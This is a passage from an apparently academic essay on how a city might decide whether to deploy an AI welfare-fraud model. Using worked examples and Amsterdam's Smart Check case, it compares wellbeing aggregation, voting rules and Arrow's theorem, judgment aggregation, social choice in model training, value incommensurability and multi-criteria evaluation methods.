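The objection from rights would remain even if every number were accurate. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that individuals have against collectives and that "resist aggregation". In the example, Drop beats Deploy only if group C's weight exceeds 2.04. If group A had 400 residents instead of 40, each still gaining two points, the weight would have to exceed 7.8. In a large enough town, small savings for everyone else could justify any fixed harm to the same 25 people.

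Utilitarians can reply that the table must understate the harm. If a wrongful investigation is as bad as the objector believes, group C's level under Deploy should be lower than 1. But even if that level is 0, Deploy still has the higher total, at 560. And even if a much lower level would reverse the result, adding more taxpayers could reverse it again.

Adler and Posner can give a more moderate reply. They claim only that overall wellbeing is morally relevant, so the total can be one consideration among several. The Green Book similarly tells officials to use summary figures for an initial ranking and then consider effects the figures omit. This makes the method much easier to defend, but officials still have to decide when another consideration should override the total.

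## Voting and other ways of combining rankings

Adding up everyone's wellbeing requires figures that officials can rarely obtain and comparisons between people that some economists think are impossible. Voting only requires people to rank the options, and each ranking counts once, whether the voter pays for the service or applies to it. In the example, the 75 people in groups A and B rank Deploy first and Drop last, and the 25 in group C rank Drop first and Deploy last, so Deploy beats each alternative by 75 votes to 25.

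Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision, offers a formal argument for accepting this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. When there are two options, only majority rule meets all four of these conditions: it gives a result for every combination of votes, it treats all voters alike, it treats both options alike, and a voter's switch towards an option never hurts that option and always breaks a tie in its favour.

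A city can have good reasons to require a two-thirds majority before it deploys a system, even though this rule doesn't treat the options alike. A court also favours one outcome when it presumes a defendant innocent. Amsterdam's alderman made a similar choice when he stopped Smart Check because nobody could rule out discrimination. In the example, a two-thirds rule would not help group C, since Deploy has 75 per cent of the votes.

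Another argument applies when people vote on a question of fact, such as whether a model finds more errors than caseworkers do. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. If 101 residents each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority has a chance of about 98 per cent. But residents who have all read the same misleading report do not judge independently. And if independent voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. The theorem also does not apply when people simply vote for what suits them.

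The main problem with equal votes is that they ignore how much each voter has at stake. Suppose each member of group C lost 20 points under Deploy instead of five. Compared with Drop, groups A and B would still gain 255 points in total and group C would lose 500, yet the vote would remain 75 to 25. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved in 2010 that a vote between two options maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. But to set those weights, the city would have to compare different people's stakes, which voting was supposed to avoid.

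### Majorities that go in a circle

With three options, majority rule can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the applicants in group B come to fear that a faulty model would delay their own cases. Their first choice is now the modified system, and their second is no system. Group C sees the modifications as cosmetic and thinks they would only make the system harder to remove later, so it ranks Modify last.

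| Group | People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Deploy | Modify | Drop |
| B | 35 | Modify | Drop | Deploy |
| C | 25 | Drop | Deploy | Modify |

A majority of 65 (groups A and C) prefers Deploy to Modify, a majority of 75 (A and B) prefers Modify to Drop, and a majority of 60 (B and C) prefers Drop to Deploy. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a *Condorcet cycle*, so whatever the city chooses, a majority prefers another option.

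The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the city council first votes between Deploy and Modify, Deploy wins, then loses to Drop. If it starts with Modify and Drop, Modify wins, then loses to Deploy. If it starts with Drop and Deploy, Drop wins, then loses to Modify. The option left for the last round always wins, so by setting the order, the chair in effect chooses the outcome.

How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are distributed. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. People affected by an AI project don't rank the options at random, so the possibility of cycles is a weak reason to reject voting in general. It is still worth asking for full rankings, because a council that holds only two votes can't tell whether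 there is a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his answer in its modern form. With three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
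2. The result is always a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
5. There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting between pairs of options breaks only condition 2. The *Borda count* avoids cycles but breaks condition 4. It gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking, here 3 for first, 2 for second and 1 for third. With the rankings in the table above, Modify gets 210 points, Deploy 205 and Drop 185. If six residents in group A move Modify from second place to last, Modify falls to 204 and Deploy wins. Those six residents preferred Deploy to Modify all along, so nobody has changed their mind about the two, yet their order in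 the combined ranking has reversed.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and many actual combinations cause no trouble. In the original example, majority rule ranks Deploy above Modify and Modify above Drop without contradiction. Some political scientists, following William Riker, concluded from the theorem that there is no such thing as the will of the people, but that conclusion is too strong when applied to a particular vote.

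The economist Amartya Sen drew a different lesson, that rankings contain too little information. A ranking shows that group C prefers Drop to Deploy, but not whether Deploy would ruin its members or slightly annoy them. If wellbeing can be compared between people, Arrow's conditions, adapted to use this extra information, no longer conflict. Adding up everyone's wellbeing satisfies them, and so does judging by the worst-off person alone. So a town that uses voting to avoid comparing people's wellbeing gives up information that would let it escape Arrow's result.

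Asking people to grade the options is a more modest way to get extra information. Under *median grading*, each option receives the middle grade when its grades are sorted. If people graded the options by their wellbeing in the original example, Deploy would get 7, Modify 6 and Drop 5. This method meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, but the median for Deploy would be the same whether group C gave it 1 or 6. Grades also need to mean the same thing to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

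Even condition 3 can mislead when people are unsure what will happen to them. Suppose all 60 applicants expect to be among the 35 who get faster decisions. Everyone then prefers Deploy, but 25 are mistaken. Philosophers call this *spurious unanimity*, because the people who agree hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

### Rewards for misreporting

The six residents in group A who moved Modify to last place may really have ranked it second. If so, they got their favourite option by submitting a false ranking. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have answered that his scheme was for honest people.

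The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that other rules have the same weakness. If a rule picks a single winner for every combination of rankings, and at least three options can win, then some voter will do better by misreporting in some situation, unless the same person always gets their way. The theorem does not imply that such situations are common or that voters will notice them.

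Misreporting is often risky. In the example, Deploy wins if between six and 19 members of group A falsely put Modify last. If more than 20 do so, the extra points make Drop win, which is the option they like least. To succeed, the group would need to know the other rankings fairly precisely and limit how many of its members misreport. This would be hard in a national election, but it may be manageable in a local dispute over one AI system, where three organised groups have already announced their positions. False rankings would also make the ballots worse evidence for the city. An official who read them would conclude that some taxpayers objected to the modifications, and might spend money addressing an objection that nobody held.

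### Rankings that fit on one line

Black's theorem describes a common situation in which majority voting works well. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. Tax rates are a typical example, since someone who wants 30 per cent will usually prefer 35 to 40. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings, majorities never form a cycle. The favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites, beats every other option.

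The original rankings are single-peaked on the line Deploy, Modify, Drop, which runs from keeping the whole system to keeping none of it. An even number of voters can cause a tie, but here the two middle voters on the line, the 50th and 51st, both favour Deploy, so Deploy wins.

No ordering of the three options along a line makes every group's ranking single-peaked. If one did, the middle option would be no group's last choice, but in the cycle each option is some group's last choice. Morreau (2025) reaches the same conclusion directly from Black's theorem in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, since single-peaked rankings could not have produced a cycle.

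Group C broke the pattern because it doubted that the modifications were real. Suppose an independent test convinced its members that they were, and they went back to ranking Modify above Deploy. If group B still ranked Modify first, Modify would beat Deploy by 60 to 40 and Drop by 75 to 25. The groups would still disagree about the best option, but they would agree that the dispute is about how much of the system to keep. Political theorists call this *meta-agreement*, and experiments can test whether discussion tends to produce it.

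Majority rule has a further advantage when rankings are limited in this way. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin consider a set of conditions for voting rules, including equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of options and no reward for misreporting. They prove that if some rule meets all the conditions for a given range of possible rankings, majority rule is the only one that does.

None of this protects a minority. The original rankings are single-peaked, and the majority's choice still takes group C from 6 to 1. The median voter is not obliged to choose a compromise such as Modify, and 75 people who share a favourite can win without one. If the same groups vote on ten similar projects, group C may lose all ten votes. Requiring a minority's consent, or letting it veto a share of the options proportional to its size, would protect it, but both depart from majority rule.

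### Voting on reasons

Public bodies usually have to give reasons for a decision, so a city might ask people for their judgements instead of their rankings. Suppose it approves a project only if the project is both useful and fair. Group A thinks it is both. Group B thinks it is fair but doubts that it will speed anything up. Group C thinks it is useful but unfair.

| Group | People | Useful? | Fair? | Go ahead? |
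|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 35 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | | Yes (65) | Yes (75) | No (60) |

A majority of groups can judge a project useful, a majority can judge it fair, and a majority can still conclude that it should not go ahead, even when every group reasons correctly from its own views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces modern work on this problem, called the *discursive dilemma*, to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. They described a court of three judges in which one majority finds that a contract forbade an act, another finds that the defendant did it, and a third finds the defendant not liable.

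Under a *premise-based* rule, the city counts the votes on usefulness and fairness and uses those results to decide whether to go ahead. The project is approved although only 40 people support it. Under a *conclusion-based* rule, the city counts only the votes on the project itself, and the project is rejected. The city then cannot publish a reason for the rejection that a majority supports, because most residents consider the project useful and most consider it fair.

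The better rule depends partly on why the city is asking. If it wants to draw on what residents know about separate questions of fact, it has some reason to count the votes on each premise, since Condorcet's argument about reliable majorities applies to each. That argument is weaker for fairness, which is partly a question of value, than for a claim about processing times. If the city wants to know whether residents will accept the project, the 60 refusals are the relevant figure.

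The premise-based rule also gives voters a reason to misreport their views. Group B opposes the project but thinks it is fair. If its members vote "unfair", only group A's 40 votes for fairness remain, and the project fails, as group B wants. Under the conclusion-based rule, group B can get the same result by voting honestly.

If an agency has one panel review an AI project's usefulness and another review its fairness, and proceeds if both approve, it is using a premise-based rule, perhaps without having chosen to. The outcome then depends heavily on who writes the list of questions. A vote on whether Smart Check was useful and fair could have missed the Participation Council's objection about democratic control.

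The dilemma has no general solution. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for judgements. When the questions are connected in ways like these, the only rule that meets four basic requirements is to follow one fixed person. The requirements are that the rule accepts all consistent sets of judgements, always returns a complete and consistent verdict, respects unanimity, and settles each question solely by the votes on that question. The premise-based rule does not meet the last requirement, because it ignores the votes on the project itself.

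### Votes in the development of AI systems

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to AI, mostly to study how to train or steer a system rather than whether a town should have it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) cover both in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They list points in a system's development at which the people it affects could take part in decisions, starting with whether to authorise the intended use at all. They argue that each purpose needs its own authorisation, since organisations often reuse a system for new purposes.

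The authorisation can be a simple vote for or against, or it can set conditions that the finished system must meet. For setting conditions, Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people first choose a small set of measures, by a voting method that represents different groups fairly, and then choose a threshold for each measure by taking the median of everyone's proposals. If Amsterdam's residents had used this procedure to agree beforehand on a measure of bias and the largest acceptable gap, officials could have checked the pilot's results against that limit. Instead, the alderman had to decide afterwards how much uncertainty was too much.

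However, the median can ignore the people most at risk when their answers are extreme. Suppose three groups each propose a limit on the model's false positive rate. Group C, whose members are at risk of wrongful investigation, proposes 5 per cent, group A 20 and group B 30. The median is 20. It would still be 20 if group C proposed zero or group B proposed 100, so nobody gains by exaggerating. But it would also be 20 if group C proposed 15, so the result does not reflect how strict a limit group C wants.

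Bachmann and colleagues doubt that equal votes are always appropriate, because a system may affect some people much more than others. They propose that the public also decide how much weight each group should have. That is reasonable, but the decision about weights needs a voting rule too, and if that rule gives everyone an equal vote, group C again has 25 votes out of 100. Bachmann and colleagues also report no existing method that chooses measures and thresholds jointly and guarantees fairness. This gap would have mattered for Smart Check, because a strict limit on one measure of wrongful flagging can make a limit on another hard to meet.

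Training a language model on human feedback also involves a kind of vote. People compare pairs of the model's responses, a program learns from these comparisons to score responses, and developers then adjust the model to produce responses with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised case with unlimited comparisons, the standard method ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. If developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the method instead follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the cycle above, Copeland would produce a three-way tie, and Borda would choose Modify. Developers who treat disagreement as random error may therefore choose between two voting rules without realising it.

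Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, but it doesn't always do so. In the original example, Deploy wins the count with 250 points to Modify's 200, even though a quarter of the people rank it last.

They also warn that near-copies of a response can distort the scores, and the same can happen when a city draws up a list of options. In the earlier cycle, Modify led Deploy by 210 points to 205. Suppose a second supplier then offers an almost identical version of Deploy, which everyone ranks just below the original. With four options, voters give 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Adding the copy makes Deploy the winner with 305 points, against 245 each for Modify and Drop and 205 for the copy.

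The findings about training have limited bearing on whether a project is good. The people who compare responses do not judge whether anyone should deploy the model, and they may not include the people a deployment would harm. A welfare office could install a chatbot that perfectly matched the raters' preferences and still leave applicants worse off.

An earlier approach, *virtual democracy*, came closer to letting affected people govern a system. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described a tool for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build models of their own views on who should receive donations. When a donation came in, the models ranked the possible recipients and a Borda count combined the rankings. This gave people a say in many small decisions they had no time to make themselves. But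 the rankings covered only where the food should go, not whether the charity should use such a tool. A model of a person's past judgements also can't account for new arguments that might change that person's mind.

A related proposal was to average people's moral preferences. It drew on the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Michael Feffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can produce a tyranny of the majority. They considered two groups, each with uniform views, and counted how often the smaller group prevailed in disagreements. Even when everyone reported honestly, the minority won a smaller share of disagreements than its share of the population, and it won fewer as the groups' views moved further apart. When people misreported strategically, the majority won every disagreement in any stable outcome of the kind the researchers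 studied.

A rule that gives everyone's views equal weight may still give a quarter of the people very little influence. Suppose each case has two features, and an arrow of fixed length represents how each member of a group weighs them. The system follows the average of everyone's arrows. If a minority of 25 per cent has arrows at right angles to the majority's, and cases are evenly spread, the minority gets its way in about 20 per cent of the cases on which the groups disagree. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, it gets its way in about 9 per cent. Residents judging a project should therefore ask how often the system will decide in each group's favour over thousands of cases.

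Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, make the choice of rule explicit. Their method looks for the group position that lies closest to everyone's individual positions, and a number *p* determines how to measure closeness. For a single question, the method chooses the position *s* that minimises

|r₁ − s|^p + |r₂ − s|^p + … + |rₙ − s|^p

where each *r* is one person's position. When *p* is 1, the answer is the median, so a bare majority that agrees can settle it. As *p* grows, large disagreements count for more, and in the limit the method minimises the single largest disagreement. They call the first rule utilitarian and the last egalitarian.

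The first test of the method covered 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had taken part in a survey on energy policy. The utilitarian rule ranked cost-effectiveness and the protection of nature and landscape joint first, above leadership, cooperation and self-determination. The egalitarian rule tied all five values, which gives a council no guidance. In a second test, on 34 European countries weighted by population, the utilitarian rule ranked permissiveness above religiosity and the egalitarian rule did the opposite.

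The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" can mislead, because the utilitarian rule does not add up wellbeing and the egalitarian rule protects the people with the most unusual views, who may not be badly off. The European test measured each country's preference for religiosity by the share of its people who considered religion important. The share was 94 per cent in Georgia and 22 per cent in the Czech Republic. The egalitarian result was 58 per cent, halfway between the two, and the population weights had no effect on it.

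Officials deciding on an AI project can use the work of Lera-Leri and colleagues to check whether a group's priorities depend on the rule used to combine them. But a ranking of values is not enough to rank projects. A town that puts cost-effectiveness above protecting the landscape still has to decide how much landscape it would give up for a given saving.

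## Comparing options when values share no common scale

Values are *incommensurable* if no common scale can measure them. Some economists and philosophers doubt that there is a correct rate for exchanging landscape for savings. They see privacy, dignity, speed and savings as different kinds of value, and think a sound assessment reports each in its own terms instead of converting them all into euros or points.

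*Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) traces the idea to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who in 1919 compared two factories that make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, prices show which is cheaper. A planner without prices has to consider how much coal later generations will need, whether solar and water power will improve, and how great a risk of people freezing is acceptable. Neurath thought no single unit could measure all this. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek replied that without a common unit, nobody could use resources rationally.

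Their objection still has force. Suppose one city department gives up €30,000 a year to spare 12 people a wrongful investigation, or €2,500 per person. If another department refuses to spend €1,000 to prevent one, the city could move money between them and protect more people for the same sum. This is a good reason to check decisions about the same harm against each other, but it does not show that the city needs a single figure that also covers privacy, dignity and speed. Martinez-Alier and colleagues object to basing a decision about a natural area on its money value alone, but not to estimating that value.

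### Incommensurable but comparable

People can sometimes compare two options even when the values involved have no common scale. A system that searches every applicant's medical records to save a city €10 a year is plainly worse than one that checks 15 routine items to save millions, and we can see this without a unit for both privacy and money. Andersson and Herlitz note in *Value Incommensurability* that some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Ruth Chang distinguishes the two terms, and calls two options incomparable only if nothing positive can be said about how they compare.

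Harder cases arise when each option is much better in some respects and much worse in others. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy. The *small-improvement argument* has three premises:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.

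If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. So they are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better. The same may be true of Deploy and Modify. If residents have studied both and found neither better overall, a €100 discount on Deploy is unlikely to make it the better option, though it would if the two were equally good.

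A possible reply is that one option is better and we just don't know which. Chang answers with the example of choosing between coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both may find neither nicer, even after the tea is made slightly more fragrant, and this person doesn't seem to be missing any relevant fact. Ignorance is a more convincing explanation for AI projects, because a city rarely knows how a system will affect people.

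The main rival explanation is vagueness. The philosopher John Broome defends it in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, where he compares "better" with "redder". Pure red is redder than a reddish orange, and bluish purple is not, but some shades between pure red and bluish purple are borderline cases. "Redder" has many acceptable precise meanings, and a claim that uses the word is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On this view, Deploy is better than Modify on some precise meanings of "better" and worse on others, so neither is definitely better.

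Broome used to rely on a further principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but the same can't be said of Y compared with X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about their size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France is not definitely better than Ireland. Broome still thinks vagueness explains why borderline comparisons shift gradually. As shades become redder, they count as redder than the orange on more of the precise meanings.

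Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. She imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, Talentlessi, each slightly less creative than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. She argues that one small step cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither is more creative and they are not equal. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague. If so, the argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap.

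The dispute affects how an official can defend a choice. If Broome is right, the official may pick one acceptable meaning of "better" and apply it. If Chang is right, the options are on a par, and the city has to commit to one without claiming that it was already better.

### Ranking with a range of weights

Partial agreement about weights can still rule options out. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed *partial comparability*, a middle position between comparing people's wellbeing exactly and not comparing it at all. Suppose residents cannot agree on a weight for the wellbeing of group C but do agree that it should be between 1 and 2:

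| Weight on group C | Deploy | Modify | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 585 | 550 | 455 |
| 1.5 | 597.5 | 600 | 530 |
| 2 | 610 | 650 | 605 |

Drop has the lowest total at every weight in the range, so the city can rule it out. Deploy and Modify can't be ranked against each other, because Deploy has the higher total at low weights and Modify has the higher total at high ones. A narrower range gives a more complete ranking. Deploy would rank first if residents agreed on a range from 1 to 1.4, but none of the options could be ranked if they agreed only that the weight should be above zero.

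With this method, part of the dispute is now about where to set the limits of the range. A member of group C who thinks the weight should be 3 would object to a ceiling of 2, because Drop has the highest total when the weight is 3. But people may find it easier to agree that a weight is unreasonable than to agree on the right one.

Sen also suggested that when a ranking is incomplete, one may choose any option that is not worse than any other available option. The city may then choose Deploy or Modify, but not Drop. Andersson and Herlitz show that this rule can lead to a worse option when choices come one after another. Suppose the agreed range of weights is 1 to 2.5. Modify still beats Drop at every weight, but Deploy is now unranked against both. The city chooses Deploy over Modify, as the rule allows. A year later the supplier no longer offers the modifications, and the city chooses Drop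 over Deploy, which the rule also allows. It ends up with Drop, although it could have had Modify, which was better at every weight.

One remedy is to record which weights would justify each decision. Choosing Deploy over Modify makes sense only if the weight is below about 1.47, and choosing Drop over Deploy only if it is above 2.04. The city may change its mind between the two decisions, but it should say so, because no single weight justifies both. Some philosophers recommend the stricter remedy of making a plan and sticking to it, but it is not obvious why a city should keep to a plan if its options change.

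Using a second criterion to break the deadlock creates another problem, because withdrawing an option the city would not have chosen can change its choice. Suppose the city picks the cheapest option that has not been eliminated, and that Drop costs least and Modify most. With all three available, Modify eliminates Drop, and the city picks Deploy because it is cheaper than Modify. If Modify is unavailable, nothing eliminates Drop, and the city picks Drop instead.

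The city could also let someone else choose between the remaining options. Andersson and Herlitz describe such a proposal for medicine, in which the patient chooses if neither of two treatments is better for their health. It is less clear who would take the patient's role in an AI project, since Deploy and Modify affect all three groups.

### A separate ranking for each group

Sen's approach still needs wellbeing scores that are roughly comparable between people. *Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis*, which the transport researcher Cathy Macharis developed in Brussels, lets each group rank the options by its own standards. Te Boveldt, in *Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis*, sets out the procedure:

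1. The organisers list at least two options and identify the groups whose views they should consider.
2. Each group chooses its own criteria and gives each one a weight.
3. The organisers or outside experts choose indicators for the criteria and score the options on them.
4. The organisers calculate a ranking for each group and show all the rankings side by side.
5. The groups discuss the results. If they cannot agree, the organisers can add new options and repeat the analysis.

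In the invented example, group C might choose three criteria and receive these scores out of 10:

| Group C's criteria | Weight | Deploy | Modify | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from wrongful investigation | 60% | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Privacy | 30% | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Speed of decisions | 10% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Weighted score | | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The weighted scores match group C's wellbeing levels in the original example. If groups A and B followed the same steps and also reached their original levels, the display would show them ranking the options in the opposite order to C. No group ranks Modify last, so it is a natural place to start a discussion.

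The rows behind each score may be more useful than the rankings. Group C gives Modify only 4 for freedom from wrongful investigation, the criterion with the most weight. The city could therefore design a fourth option in which a second caseworker checks every flag before an investigation begins. If that slowed decisions only slightly, group C's score might rise without much loss to group B.

The results depend on weights that people may find hard to choose, as te Boveldt warns. If group C raised the weight on speed above 40 per cent and kept the other two in the same proportion to each other, Modify would overtake Drop. People within a group may also have different priorities, which a single set of weights hides.

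Averaging the groups' scores would require the kind of comparison between groups that separate rankings were meant to avoid. If the organisers rescaled each group's scores so that its best option got 100 and its worst 0, the averages would be about 67 for Deploy, 57 for Modify and 33 for Drop. This rescaling would treat the two-point gap between group A's best and worst options as equal to group C's five-point gap.

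The LOOPER project used the method to assess solutions to mobility problems in Brussels from the viewpoints of transport operators, non-governmental organisations, citizens and authorities. Te Boveldt, who works at the university where Macharis developed the method, says that it can support negotiation but "itself is not a conflict-solving tool", and that the groups must be willing to cooperate. In the example, groups A and B could study the display and still insist on Deploy.

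### Ranking without trade-offs

Group C's weighted score follows a *compensatory rule*, since a high enough score for speed can make up for any loss of privacy. Martinez-Alier and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis is compensatory throughout, because enough money on one side can offset anything on the other. A *non-compensatory rule* does not allow such offsets.

The economist Giuseppe Munda built such a rule into social multi-criteria evaluation. In *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation (SMCE)* (2003), he separates two difficulties. The first is that experts describe a project in terms that do not reduce to one another, such as days, euros and legal risks. The second is that groups in society hold different but legitimate values. His method therefore uses two tables, one for how the project performs on each criterion and one for how it affects each group.

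The European Commission's research centre has turned the method into software for assessing policies. *SOCRATES Manual* (Munda, Azzini and colleagues, 2022) explains how to use it. Researchers first identify the groups and find out what they want, then translate this into criteria. They fill in an *impact matrix*, which shows how each option performs on each criterion, in that criterion's original unit, and a second matrix for the groups. The software then ranks the options and tests how much the ranking depends on the inputs.

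An impact matrix for the invented example might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Criterion | Deploy | Modify | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings per year | €60,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| Average wait for a decision | 5 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| Wrongful investigations per year | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Personal data items used per applicant | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Ease of contesting a decision | Poor | Good | Fair |

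The software uses the *Kemeny rule*, which compares options in pairs on each criterion. The rule scores every possible ranking by adding up the weights of the criteria that favor each pair's order, then selects the ranking with the highest score. With equal weights, Modify beats Deploy on three of the five criteria, Modify beats Drop on three, and Drop beats Deploy on three, so the resulting ranking is Modify, Drop, Deploy.

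Doubling the savings from Deploy would not change this, because Deploy already wins on savings and the rule ignores the margin. A city using the rule therefore cannot justify a loss of privacy just by pointing to a larger saving. But the rule also ignores the size of harms. If Deploy caused 25 wrongful investigations a year instead of 20, or 200 in a larger town, its place in the ranking would stay the same. Martinez-Alier and colleagues suggest combining such rules with a *veto threshold*, a level of performance so bad that it disqualifies an option. The city would then need another way to set the threshold.

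The rule's result also depends on how the criteria are weighted. Equal weights give three-fifths of the total to how the city treats applicants, because three of the five criteria concern it. Suppose the city instead gives a third of the weight to savings, a third to waiting time and a third to the other three criteria together. Deploy then beats each of the other options with two-thirds of the weight, and the ranking becomes Deploy, Modify, Drop. Deploy moves from last place to first although no entry in the matrix has changed. An analyst could produce the same effect less visibly by merging some criteria or splitting others.

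Munda argues that weighting criteria means weighting the social groups that care about them. He therefore opposes taking the weights from participants, as multi-actor analysis does. He prefers to derive them from a few explicit ethical positions and show the ranking under each. For this matrix, the city would publish both rankings and state the idea of equal treatment behind each. Residents could then see what they disagreed about, though they would still have to choose.

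As with the Borda count, adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three criteria have weights of 40, 35 and 25 and rank the options in a cycle, as the groups did in the voting example when B feared delays. If the city considers only Deploy and Drop, Drop wins by 60 to 40. If it adds Modify, the ranking with the most support is Deploy, Modify, Drop, which puts Deploy above Drop even though neither option's performance has changed.

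The second matrix, used for what Munda and colleagues call equity analysis, shows how each option affects each group and which groups have similar enough interests to form a coalition. A simplified version, using the original wellbeing scores, adds up the differences between two groups across the three options. The total is 3 for groups A and B, 9 for A and C, and 12 for B and C, so A and B are the likely allies. *A conflict analysis approach for illuminating distributional issues in sustainability policy* (Munda, 2009) uses more elaborate mathematics, partly because fieldwork usually yields verbal ratings, not numbers. It also adds a ranking of the options and a veto index, and allows analysts to give groups different weights. Measuring the distance between groups brings back some comparison between people, since "bad" has to mean roughly the same for each of them.

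Munda tried an earlier version of the two-part analysis in Troina, a Sicilian town of about 10,000 people. Control of the town's water supply was divided among several bodies that had no effective dialogue. This was the real difficulty, although many people assumed that the town was short of water. The researchers studied official documents, interviewed influential residents and surveyed a random sample of the population. They then compared leaving things as they were with several alternatives, including an information campaign. They also added groups from outside the town after realising its water mattered to people elsewhere.

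The researchers were surprised that the information campaign ranked first and that leaving things as they were ranked near the bottom. The analysis by group helped explain why nothing had changed. Leaving things as they were ranked low for some groups but medium or high for the rest, including almost all the powerful ones. Munda calls this an impasse, not a real balance of interests. The mayor's administration took up the idea of a public exhibition on water management, although it was politically risky, and lost the next election. Munda does not say whether the decision and the defeat were connected.

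The Troina case is a good reason to keep the two analyses separate, since a ranking by criteria alone would have shown that the arrangement was poor but not who benefited from it. However, the researchers judged how each option would affect each group, and Munda admits that such judgements can be subjective and sometimes arbitrary. He defends them partly because public meetings have their own biases. When his colleagues studied a proposed ski development in the Pyrenees, some local people would not speak openly in group discussions because they feared for their jobs or their place in the community. The researchers needed anonymous questionnaires and private interviews to learn what these people thought.

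### Criteria for judging an algorithm

Neither method specifies which criteria to use for an AI system. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, offer a list of eleven values, drawn mainly from published statements of AI ethics. They arrange the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar aims, and values on opposite sides may conflict:

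| Part of the circle | Values | Opposite part |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Privacy, security, performance | Openness |
| Openness | Transparency, explainability | Conservation |
| Universalism | Respect for public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment |
| Individual empowerment | Contestability, human control, human agency | Universalism |

Each value has more specific criteria. For each criterion, an assessor can look for evidence, which may be a measurement, a working practice or a document. For privacy, the criteria include consent and the right to have data erased, and the evidence includes a written declaration of consent and a procedure for complaints. For contestability, an assessor would check whether people know who can challenge a decision and how.

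Yurrita and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary system that accepts or refuses life insurance applications. The developers want to explain its decisions, but some methods of explanation compare an applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical details. Explainability and privacy are on opposite sides of the circle, so developers using the framework can see that the two conflict. The framework also includes ways to present the issue to different people. Developers and auditors might use software that shows which changes to an application would have reversed a refusal, while applicants would get plain answers to questions such as "why?" and "why not?".

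An assessor who applied the framework to Smart Check would have covered more than the bias measurements that occupied Amsterdam's developers. The Participation Council's objections to the use of personal data and to the lack of transparency fit two of the framework's values directly. The Council's objection about democratic control fits a criterion under human control, which is whether to delegate a decision to an automated system at all. The assessor would have had to record that question as unanswered.

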